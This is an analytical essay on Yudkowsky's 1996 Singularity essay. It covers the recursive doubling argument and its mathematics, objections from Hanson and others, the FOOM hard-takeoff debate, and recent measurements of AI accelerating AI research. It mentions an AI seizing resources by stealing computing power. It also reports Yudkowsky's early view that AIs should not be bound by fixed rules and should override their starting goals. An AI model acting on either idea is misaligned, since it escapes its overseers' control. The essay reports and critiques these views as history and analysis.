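# Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" and the early case for hastening superintelligence

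## What the 1996 essay said

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he put "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. His first main argument is that once artificial intelligences do the research that makes computers faster, each improvement arrives sooner than the one before, and the process runs away within a few years. His second is that nobody alive today can describe a world run by minds much smarter than ours. He advises reaching that world as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known opponents of hastening superintelligence, which is much of the reason people still read the essay.

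The underlying idea was about thirty years old by then. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes this to be the basic argument on which later writers built. Some of the urgency also dates from Good's paper, where he wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

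The word "Singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence exists and older models of the future stop working. He had used the term in print in 1983, but it spread through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also saw no reason why the new minds would not create still smarter ones, even faster.

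In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled finding the idea in Vinge's *True Names*, which he had taken out of the library. On page 47 he read that history would reach "a kind of singularity" where extrapolation breaks down. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published the 1996 essay a few months later and, he wrote in 1998, "got large chunks of it wrong".

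The essay's first readers were the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for technologies that might take people beyond ordinary human limits. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, posted to the group's email list on 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two new web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". One was a guide to enhancing human intelligence with current technology, and the other was the essay. He promised that the essay would drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans must be, explain why discussing life after the Singularity is futile, and supply an "Interim Meaning Of Life". The announcement doesn't mention computing speeds, although the essay's passage about them is the one that later readers kept quoting.

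### The doubling argument

That passage starts from Moore's law, the observation that the density of computer chips, and loosely the power of computers, doubles every 18 to 24 months. In the version copied into Papworth's (2005) blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Yudkowsky says first that computing speed doubles every two years, then that it doubles every two years "of work", and finally that it doubles every two "subjective" years of work.

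The argument depends on those few added words. Adding "of work" makes the sentence a claim about causes, that chips get faster because engineers spend two years improving them and not merely because time passes. Adding "subjective" extends the claim to engineers that are machines. A subjective year is a year's worth of thinking as the thinker experiences it, so a mind running twice as fast as a human gets two of them in every calendar year. If the engineers are AIs running on the chips they design, each two subjective years of work takes less calendar time than the last.

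If AI researchers match human researchers at the start and take two years to double the speed of computers, they can then move to the new hardware, think twice as fast, and do the next two years of work in one. The third doubling takes six months, and the fourth takes three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … has infinitely many terms but sums to 4. After *n* doublings, the AIs run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. After ten doublings, they run at about 1,000 times human speed, with a day and a half left before the four years are up. After twenty, they run at about a million times human speed, with two minutes left.

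The argument requires the AIs to become faster than human chip designers, but not more skilled. By the time they think a thousand times faster than people, they have done only twenty subjective years of work, which is as long as human engineers would need for the same ten doublings at the old rate.

The stepwise sum has one artificial feature, which is that the researchers keep their old speed until a doubling is complete and then jump to the new one. The alternative is to let every small gain reach them at once. Write *S* for their speed relative to a human, *t* for calendar years and *τ* for subjective years. On the researchers' own clock Moore's law is ordinary exponential growth with a two-year doubling time:

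dS/dτ = (ln 2 / 2) S

But their clock runs *S* times as fast as the calendar, so dτ/dt = S. Multiplying the two gives the growth rate in calendar time:

dS/dt = (ln 2 / 2) S²

If S = 1 at the start, the solution is S = 1 / (1 − (ln 2 / 2) t). The speed becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at t = 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

Because the right-hand side is *S²*, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity on a particular day. This is hyperbolic growth. If the right-hand side were *S*, growth would be exponential, with a constant doubling time and a finite speed on every date. Mathematicians call the point where a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity a singularity, a coincidence that Yudkowsky enjoyed.

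| Doublings | Speed (human = 1) | Subjective years worked | Calendar years, stepwise | Calendar years, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 | 2.883 |
| no end | infinite | infinite | 4 | 2.885 |

The continuous version ends thirteen months earlier because the researchers benefit from the first half of a doubling while they work on the second half. Each doubling therefore takes about 72 per cent as long as in the stepwise sum. Which version is more accurate would depend on how soon the designers could run on chips built from their improved designs. The difference doesn't affect the overall argument, since both versions reach infinity within a few years.

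Yudkowsky tried the argument out on the list before he announced the essay. Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, had suggested that the difficulty of getting smarter might grow so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. On 16 November, Yudkowsky (1996) answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* with a four-line version of the doublings and claimed that "recursive Moore's Law" could outpace any task, however its difficulty grew. The next day, Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the step to subjective years needed more support.

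Yudkowsky took the argument less seriously than that exchange suggests. On 28 November he wrote to someone whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of matter atom by atom. In this letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the doublings as a quick introduction and then called such arguments "actually totally implausible". They were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. A few days later he was drafting a pamphlet to introduce outsiders to the Singularity, and he put the doublings first as the easiest argument to understand, with the note "Attention-catcher". Damien Sullivan, a list member writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), warned in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that the readers most worth reaching were the most likely to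 see through it. Yudkowsky therefore used the same few lines as a knock-down reply in mid-November and as a hook for beginners about two weeks later. The second use fits better with what he told the list in 1998, which was that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario.

### An earlier version by Solomonoff

The argument also predates the essay. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion", to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, and credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and a "succinct version" to Yudkowsky. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) began with the cost of computing, which he assumed halved every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, twice as many researchers would be at work and the halving time would itself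 halve.

He wrote this as two equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with today's human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A c

The first equation describes money turning into researchers. The second describes researchers making computing cheaper, with *A* set at (ln 2)/4 so that a community of constant size gives the familiar four-year halving. Together they yield dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, which again contains the square of *c*. For any positive level of spending, *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. If *R* is 1, a year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, and *c* becomes infinite in between four and five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and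 with a hundredth, more than twenty-one.

In Solomonoff's model, the number of researchers grows because someone keeps buying more of them, so the date depends on a budget. Yudkowsky's researchers instead speed up on hardware they design themselves, and nobody has to pay for it. Solomonoff was also more cautious about the outcome. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid, and he settled for a hundredfold growth of the research community over the eleven years.

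### 2021, 2025 or 2035

The doubling argument gives a length of time, so it needs a starting point to give a date. In the letter of 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that the computers of the day performed 10¹². With a doubling every eighteen months, he put the Singularity in "approximately 2025". His calculation is easy to reconstruct. Closing a 100,000-fold gap takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, so computers match the brain in late 2021. The runaway phase then lasts three years instead of four, because the first doubling takes eighteen months instead of two years, which puts the Singularity in late 2024.

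These projections are not robust. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date when computers match it by five years. If the doubling time is two years instead of eighteen months, with everything else the same, that date moves to about 2030.

The essay gave yet another date, at least for a time. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quoted the passage at some length when the list debated the Singularity in September of that year. In his quotation, computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035", and ten years later humans are a "vanishing quantity" in the world's total computing power. Yudkowsky introduces the shrinking doublings only after this, as a correction to a forecast he calls very pessimistic. The version that circulated later goes straight from the three statements of Moore's law to the run of doublings, and a reader who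 plugs in the numbers finds that they match in 2021.

Readers have usually assumed that the last of these dates was already in the 1996 essay. Chalmers, for example, lists Yudkowsky (1996) as predicting a singularity by 2021. There are two reasons to doubt this. The first is that Yudkowsky kept revising the page. A commenter under *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on the web forum LessWrong, reported that the earliest copy they could find dated from an update in 2000, when Yudkowsky had added links to the Singularity Institute, founded that year to work towards the Singularity. Another reader had wondered how an essay from 1996 could mention the institute. By 27 May 2001 the text had reached version 1.2.5. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) opens with the question Papworth copied in 2005, about AIs doing the research.

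The other reason is Hanson's quotation, which he took from the web address Yudkowsky was giving out in December 1996. By September 1998 Yudkowsky was giving a different address in his messages, so Hanson may well have been reading an old copy left at the first one. If so, the 1996 essay said 2035.

That is not proof, and the letter's figures also make computers equal to the brain in 2021, so Yudkowsky could have worked out that date in 1996. But in the letter that November he predicted the Singularity for 2025, so it is sensible to treat 2021 as the date given in the later text. Chalmers notes that by 2010 the page was labelled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate or the reasoning from hardware trends.

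### Smarter as well as faster

Yudkowsky called his forecast pessimistic because it allowed only for gains in speed. He had advertised to the list the part of the essay that considered what would happen if the quality of thought improved too. Some of that part's original wording survives because he pasted two passages from the essay into a reply on 3 December (Yudkowsky 1996, *Re: Singularity-worship*).

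The first defines smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. This definition treats thought as building with blocks called "semantic primitives", ideas that a mind grasps without having to work them out. A mind comprehends whatever structures its blocks can form, and it invents by rearranging those structures. Yudkowsky compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP in the theory of computation. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Similarly, most people can follow a clever proof that they would never have found.

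On this account, a faster mind gets through combinations of the same building blocks sooner, while a smarter mind has different blocks. Chalmers later made a similar distinction, saying that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could in principle each happen without the other, though they would work especially well together.

The second passage describes how a mind might acquire better blocks, a step Yudkowsky called a "Perceptual Transcend". It occurs when the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next, so that whatever a mind could once comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever it could once invent becomes obvious. Learning to read is a small-scale comparison, in which a child assembles a word letter by letter while an adult sees the whole word. Yudkowsky wrote that one Perceptual Transcend from now, a mind would take in all human knowledge in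 a single flash, the way people take in a picture.

Yudkowsky thought this "fairly easy to engineer". Given enough computing power, one could automate any structure of ideas so that it works as a primitive. He left open whether the resulting mind could then invent a new *kind* of structure on top, but he thought that even structures of the old kind, built from these far larger blocks, would be enough to make what he and Vinge called a Power, a mind far beyond the human level. If that failed too, the mind would still perceive all human knowledge by brute force. He admitted that he had thought of Perceptual Transcends in "maybe thirty seconds", and expected the Powers to find something better.

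From this Yudkowsky concluded that people cannot understand the Powers. He granted that in theory any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and that a human with enough paper and patience can carry out any program, including one that amounts to a Power. But he called this practically irrelevant, because the imitation would take billions of years of labour and the person doing it would still lack the primitives needed to understand what the steps were about.

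This is a reasonable account of why a Power's *thoughts* might be closed to us, though it rests on a model of the mind that Yudkowsky sketched and never tested. The announcement also claimed that talk about life after the Singularity is futile, which assumes that if we can't follow what a mind thinks, we can't predict anything it does. In *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing about people, yet it treats them as large animals to avoid, which is a good prediction for its purposes. Humans might manage equally crude and useful predictions about their successors. Vinge's own claim in the same debate was milder than Yudkowsky's. He said that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Yudkowsky didn't keep to his own rule. In the same message that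 described Powers as incomprehensible from any human standpoint, he assured the list that they would be ethical and would not kill us.

The essay's practical conclusion was the "Interim Meaning of Life", a provisional goal Yudkowsky proposed after failing to find one that justifies itself. In the December message he worded it as "Find the Meaning via Singularity", leaving the search for such a goal to minds better able to complete it. The announcement words it more bluntly as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

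## Does the growth argument hold? Objections, the FOOM thesis and measurements

Robin Hanson, who had questioned the doublings when Yudkowsky first tried them out on the Extropians' list, returned to them on 18 September 1998. He told Yudkowsky that phrases such as "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" had to be more precise before they could support a technical argument. Hanson had skimmed Yudkowsky's web pages for an analysis of speeds. The closest thing he could find was the essay, which he discussed in his next message.

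That message and some of the replies appear in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Hanson saw two ways to read the passage. If the pace of chip progress depends on the thinking power of all humanity, the doubling time of computer hardware should have shortened as the world's population tripled after 1930, but he said it hadn't. If it depends only on the people working on hardware, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion to their numbers over the previous half-century, and it hadn't done that either. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve it. He asked whether anyone had figures on this.

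Damien Sullivan, who had doubted the passage in 1996, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. That loop had so far produced exponential growth, and he didn't see why it should become explosive.

In his answer, Yudkowsky called the passage an illustration of positive feedback and conceded that nothing justified extending the eighteen-month doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He defended it as a "least-case argument" because it leaves out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought, yet still ends in an enormous change. His own confidence had a different basis. He thought that, given a computer as powerful as a brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between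 an hour and a year later.

Hanson replied the same day that this was still by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's pages, and that Yudkowsky had to defend it against the criticisms if he wanted people to accept it as a lower bound. Hanson was right that it needed defending, because a lower bound should leave out whatever might speed growth up and keep whatever might slow it down, and the passage leaves out both.

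### Figures for Hanson's question

The disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let *E* be research effort and *S* the speed of computers, and suppose that

(1/S) dS/dt = k E^λ S^(−β)

The first number, λ, is how far extra effort speeds progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort halves the doubling time, and if λ is 0.5, it cuts the doubling time by only 29 per cent. The second, β, is how fast ideas get harder to find as computers improve. If β is 0, the hundredth doubling is as easy as the first. Now let the researchers run on the computers they design, so that effort rises in step with speed and E = S. Then

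dS/dt = k S^(1+λ−β)

The essay assumes that λ = 1 and β = 0, which makes *S* grow at a rate proportional to *S²*. But growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Economists eventually produced the figures Hanson had asked for. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) estimated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. So Hanson was right that effort had multiplied while the doubling time stayed at about two years, and the essay's β of 0 is wrong.

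The same figures give the size of the error. An eighteenfold rise is about 4.2 doublings of effort, and in those 43 years chip density doubled about 21.5 times. Since the growth rate stayed level, the extra effort must have just cancelled the extra difficulty, which makes β about 4.2/21.5, or 0.19, of λ. Each doubling therefore needed about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. In Yudkowsky's scenario each doubling supplies 100 per cent more, because the engineers are running on the chips. The runaway still happens, but with λ = 1 it takes 4.7 years instead of 4.

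Hanson's doubt about doubling the staff doesn't stop the runaway either. If λ is only 0.5, the historical record implies a β of about 0.095, still far below λ, and the runaway takes about eight years. A researcher who thinks twice as fast also avoids the duplicated work and the waiting for others' results that come with doubling the staff.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives similar figures for hardware. Each doubling of cumulative research spending has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI. Those rates correspond to a β of 0.14λ or 0.2λ, though Forethought warns that they may be somewhat too favourable.

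Sullivan's point complicates the estimate. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as company spending on research, adjusted for researchers' wages, but engineers in 2014 also had far better computers than engineers in 1971. If the computers did much of the research, then effective effort rose more than eighteenfold and β is higher than 0.19.

### Work that faster thinking cannot hurry

Hanson had published a more damaging objection three months before the exchange. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he argued that production needs many different inputs, and that any input which consistently improves more slowly than the rest eventually limits overall growth. If the cost of generating electricity fell almost to zero, for example, consumers would notice little at first, because they pay mostly for its transport. He applied the same reasoning to timescales,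 arguing that faster computing doesn't shorten the physical processes that go with it.

Suppose that a tenth of the initial two-year cycle, or 2.4 months, goes on things that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building the factory. The other 21.6 months of work shrink by half with every doubling, as in the essay, but the 2.4 months remain. The first doubling takes 24 months, the second 13.2, the third 7.8, and no later one can take less than 2.4. Growth looks hyperbolic at first but settles into an exponential. In the formula, λ falls towards zero as the researchers speed up.

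| Assumptions | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay: λ = 1, β = 0 | 12 months | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Ideas get harder: λ = 1, β = 0.19 | 13.7 months | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |
| Extra effort helps less: λ = 0.5, β = 0.095 | 18.1 months | 7.7 years | 8.2 years |
| The essay, with a tenth of the cycle fixed | 13.2 months | 5.6 years | never |

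So a small bottleneck removes the infinity, which a realistic β cannot do. Growth is still fast, since a doubling every 2.4 months is a 32-fold increase each year, and a thousandfold speed-up in 5.6 years would still justify most of what Yudkowsky wanted the passage to illustrate. But the speed depends heavily on the size of the fixed part. If it is half of the cycle, ten doublings take 12 years, compared with 20 at the old rate.

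### From faster chips to better software

Ten years later Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the matter again at length. By then Yudkowsky was defending what became known as the FOOM thesis, or hard takeoff. It holds that recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in an AI's ability makes it better at producing further gains, could take one AI from roughly human level to far beyond it very quickly. The gains would stay local to that AI rather than spread to the rest of the world.

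In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he called Moore's law a "red herring" and then ran the old argument on it once more, as an illustration. Let *y* be the subjective time that the researchers have worked, and let computer speed be e^y. Researchers who run on those computers build up subjective time at the rate

dy/dt = e^y

Since computer speed is e^y, this is the *S²* equation of the 1996 argument in different units. He again said the scenario wasn't realistic, and added that it didn't address the interesting question, which was about smarter minds.

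He used the model to separate strong feedback from weak. If Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, he suggested, the doubling time for chips might fall from 18 months to 17. If the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast. This answers Sullivan, whose loop consisted of engineers *using* computers. A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link old machines together and carry on at nearly the same pace, but neither of them had figures from inside a chip company.

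The model also covers a temporary stall in chip improvement. If ending the stall takes ten years of research, researchers running at 64 times human speed finish in about eight weeks. But this works only because Yudkowsky gave them robots that speed up as well, which assumes that no part of the research is tied to calendar time. Hanson commented that the model was "extremely stark" and omitted the usual items in even the simplest models of economic growth. He added that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would not take off in this way. For example, a program that speeds up its own code can usually do so only once.

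Five years after that, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named the quantity he considered decisive, the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. He introduced the idea by comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there led to 1.0006 new ones on average, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. With any number below 1, it would have died out. Yudkowsky similarly described three cases for AI: a "fizzle" below 1, a "combustion" just above it and an "explosion" well above it. The comparison is limited, though, because a reactor with a fixed multiplication factor above 1 has a fixed doubling time, so its reaction grows exponentially, not hyperbolically.

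In the explosion case an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals the use of more computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". This is where the FOOM thesis departs furthest from the essay, because Yudkowsky kept the feedback loop but removed its slowest part. He based his case for high returns on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to produce. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", and it is only indirect evidence about software, because natural selection does not involve research.

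Yudkowsky roughly attributed the combustion case to Hanson, noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. On this view, one AI is tiny beside an economy of seven billion people. Until AIs are a large part of that economy, most improvements in AI come from the outside world, and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Hanson's 1998 paper gives a similar reason to expect growth to be either economy-wide or not explosive. A technology can set off very fast growth only if it raises the return on the *worst* investment anyone still makes, which requires improving nearly every kind of capital. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had nonetheless predicted that the world economy would double every one to twelve months once machines could do human work. Yudkowsky answered that past growth is a poor guide, since people have never been able to spend its proceeds on larger or faster brains.

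### Does software clear the threshold?

In its report, Forethought uses a model to test the software version of the argument. The model assumes that AIs have just taken over all the work of AI research and that the stock of computers is fixed, so every further gain has to come from software. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers.

In the report's example, a single AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line is a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

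Forethought expresses this as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which corresponds to λ divided by β and has to exceed 1. For image recognition, where researchers had measured both efficiency and the number of people in the field, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8. Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, partly because efficiency figures miss new capabilities. But the researchers behind these figures had more computers for experiments every year, unlike the AIs in the model, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

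That range includes the threshold, whereas chips, at 5 or 7, are far above it. Improving software doesn't require a factory, but the returns are much lower than for chips, and nobody knows whether they are high enough for a runaway. Software also faces new bottlenecks, because training a leading AI system can take months and researchers need computers to try out their ideas. Forethought expects AIs to find ways around both and thinks a runaway is decently likely. Even without a runaway, software could improve dramatically. With a value of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, it improves about thirtyfold in just under a year before slowing down.

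### Short doubling times and shrinking ones

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Early in 2026, a post called *METR Time Horizons* put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In November, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

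A steady doubling every 3.6 months is exponential growth, whereas the essay's argument predicts that the doubling time will keep falling because AIs are doing the research. The doubling time has fallen. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. But a single change in how companies train their models could produce the same decline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, and warns that the gains may be concentrated in tasks with checkable answers.

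*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the reasoning models, took up a sizeable part of computing budgets. The doubling time would then lengthen again, the opposite of what would happen in a runaway.

The measure itself explains at most part of the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Within that range, a small improvement can therefore double a model's time horizon nearly four times. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily, so this effect can't account for fast gains on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling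 time changed by less than 10 per cent.

It is less clear how far these gains carry over to research, where the slowest step sets the pace. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. The extrapolated horizons, at an 80 per cent success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

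### How much AI speeds up AI research

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

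Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

If the estimate is about right, it gives a rough test of the essay's λ. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubled pace. Computing power was not growing any faster, so better algorithms must have been arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, and compared the result to researchers living ten days for each day that passes outside.

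This applies the essay's subjective year to people, and the gain is much smaller. If λ were 1, researchers working ten times as fast would make progress ten times as fast, but here they make it only twice as fast because their experiments still have to wait for computers. The tenfold figure comes mostly from Cotra's assumption that labour and computers matter equally, which amounts to setting λ at 0.5. The only independent check is Anthropic staff's estimates about themselves, which averaged about twelvefold.

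Whether the pace has moved up once or is still rising depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious, taking the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all the work of AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power refutes economists who expected a shortage of computers to cancel the gain entirely. Davidson thinks the more plausible bottlenecks were always the later ones, when there is far more labour but still a limited number of computers for running experiments.

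## Why Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, 1996 to 2000

The growth argument, if it holds, shows that superintelligence could arrive quickly, but not that anyone should hasten it. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for hurrying in letters, web pages and plans he wrote between 1996 and 2000. He found the world's suffering and death intolerable. He feared that a catastrophe, most likely a war fought with nanotechnology, would come before the Singularity and prevent it. He also expected superhuman minds to be ethical. These documents are good evidence of what he believed, since he wrote them before he had any reason to disown those beliefs.

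### The earliest date or the best chance

Three days after Yudkowsky announced the essay, a reader named Tim Freeman wrote to him to disagree with its goal. Yudkowsky copied their letters to the Extropians' list as *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996). Freeman wanted to maximize the probability of reaching the Singularity rather than reach it as early as possible. He thought the suffering in the meantime was small compared with what people would lose if the Singularity never happened.

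Freeman did see some overlap between the two goals. He cited a remark by Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, that the sooner it happens, the slower it will happen. If work starts early, the supporting technology is still primitive, and people have longer to plan between noticing the work and facing its consequences. But Freeman saw a good chance that the Singularity would not come by 2035, because nobody knew how to build a stable transhuman, a being enhanced beyond the human range, let alone a stable society of them.

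Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most probable. He argued that if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2035, it never would, because the world was short of time, not technology. Even an unstable transhuman, he thought, could probably reach it in three months. He dismissed Drexler's point with "Like heck", and suggested that the Singularity might come 14 hours after he, or the right enhanced humans, walked into a nanotechnology lab.

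A simple model shows what his claim requires. Suppose that every year brings the same small risk *h* of a catastrophe that rules out the Singularity, and let *q(T)* be the chance that an attempt made after *T* years turns out well. The chance of a good outcome is then

P(T) = q(T) e^(−hT)

If *q* is the same at every date, each year of delay lowers *P*, and Yudkowsky is right. But if preparation raises *q*, waiting raises *P* for as long as *q* grows each year by a fraction larger than *h*. For example, with a risk of 1 per cent a year, ten years of work that raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise *P* from 0.50 to 0.54.

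Yudkowsky gave no figure for the yearly risk, and he treated *q* as if nothing could improve it. He gave his reason in the same letter, declaring that "the Powers will be ethical" and that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow. He wrote that they would destroy humanity for its atoms, without even making backups, only if human survival threatened them *and* human life had no meaning. On 2 December, he classed the ethics of the Powers among the problems that people could leave until after the Singularity, and gave his answer as "of course". He wrote that people should make transhumans as soon as possible, and that the transhumans would handle everything else. His case for speed therefore depended on his claim that the Powers would be ethical.

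The same is true of his appeal to present suffering. He wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that 150,000 people die every day and that he wanted his four living grandparents to last until the Singularity. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, or just under 1 per cent of the six billion then alive. If a good Singularity would save everyone who lived to see it, a year's delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Freeman seems to have done, would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction. The death toll is therefore a strong reason for haste only if the extra time would not make the Singularity safer.

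### Why the Powers would be ethical

Other list members thought this certainty sounded like worship. On 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky explained his reasoning, starting from ordinary goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch that evolution has made unpleasant. Questioning such goals is useful, because someone who already has a tissue at hand doesn't need to cross the room. But he argued that the chain of reasons ends in something that evolution or upbringing supplied and that nothing justifies.

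Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself, much as a First Cause would need no earlier cause. He argued that such a goal, if it exists, applies to every mind. A mind that questions all its goals will form the idea of a self-justifying goal and adopt the search for it as a provisional goal until it finds the answer, as he had done with his Interim Meaning. He believed that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will discover this and act accordingly. If not, he didn't care, "ethically speaking", whether they ground people up for spare atoms.

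Yudkowsky concluded that programmers should not build in anything like the Laws of Robotics, the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction that forbid robots to harm people. He thought the Powers would be ethical only if the goal they discovered could override the goals they started with, so fixed rules might backfire.

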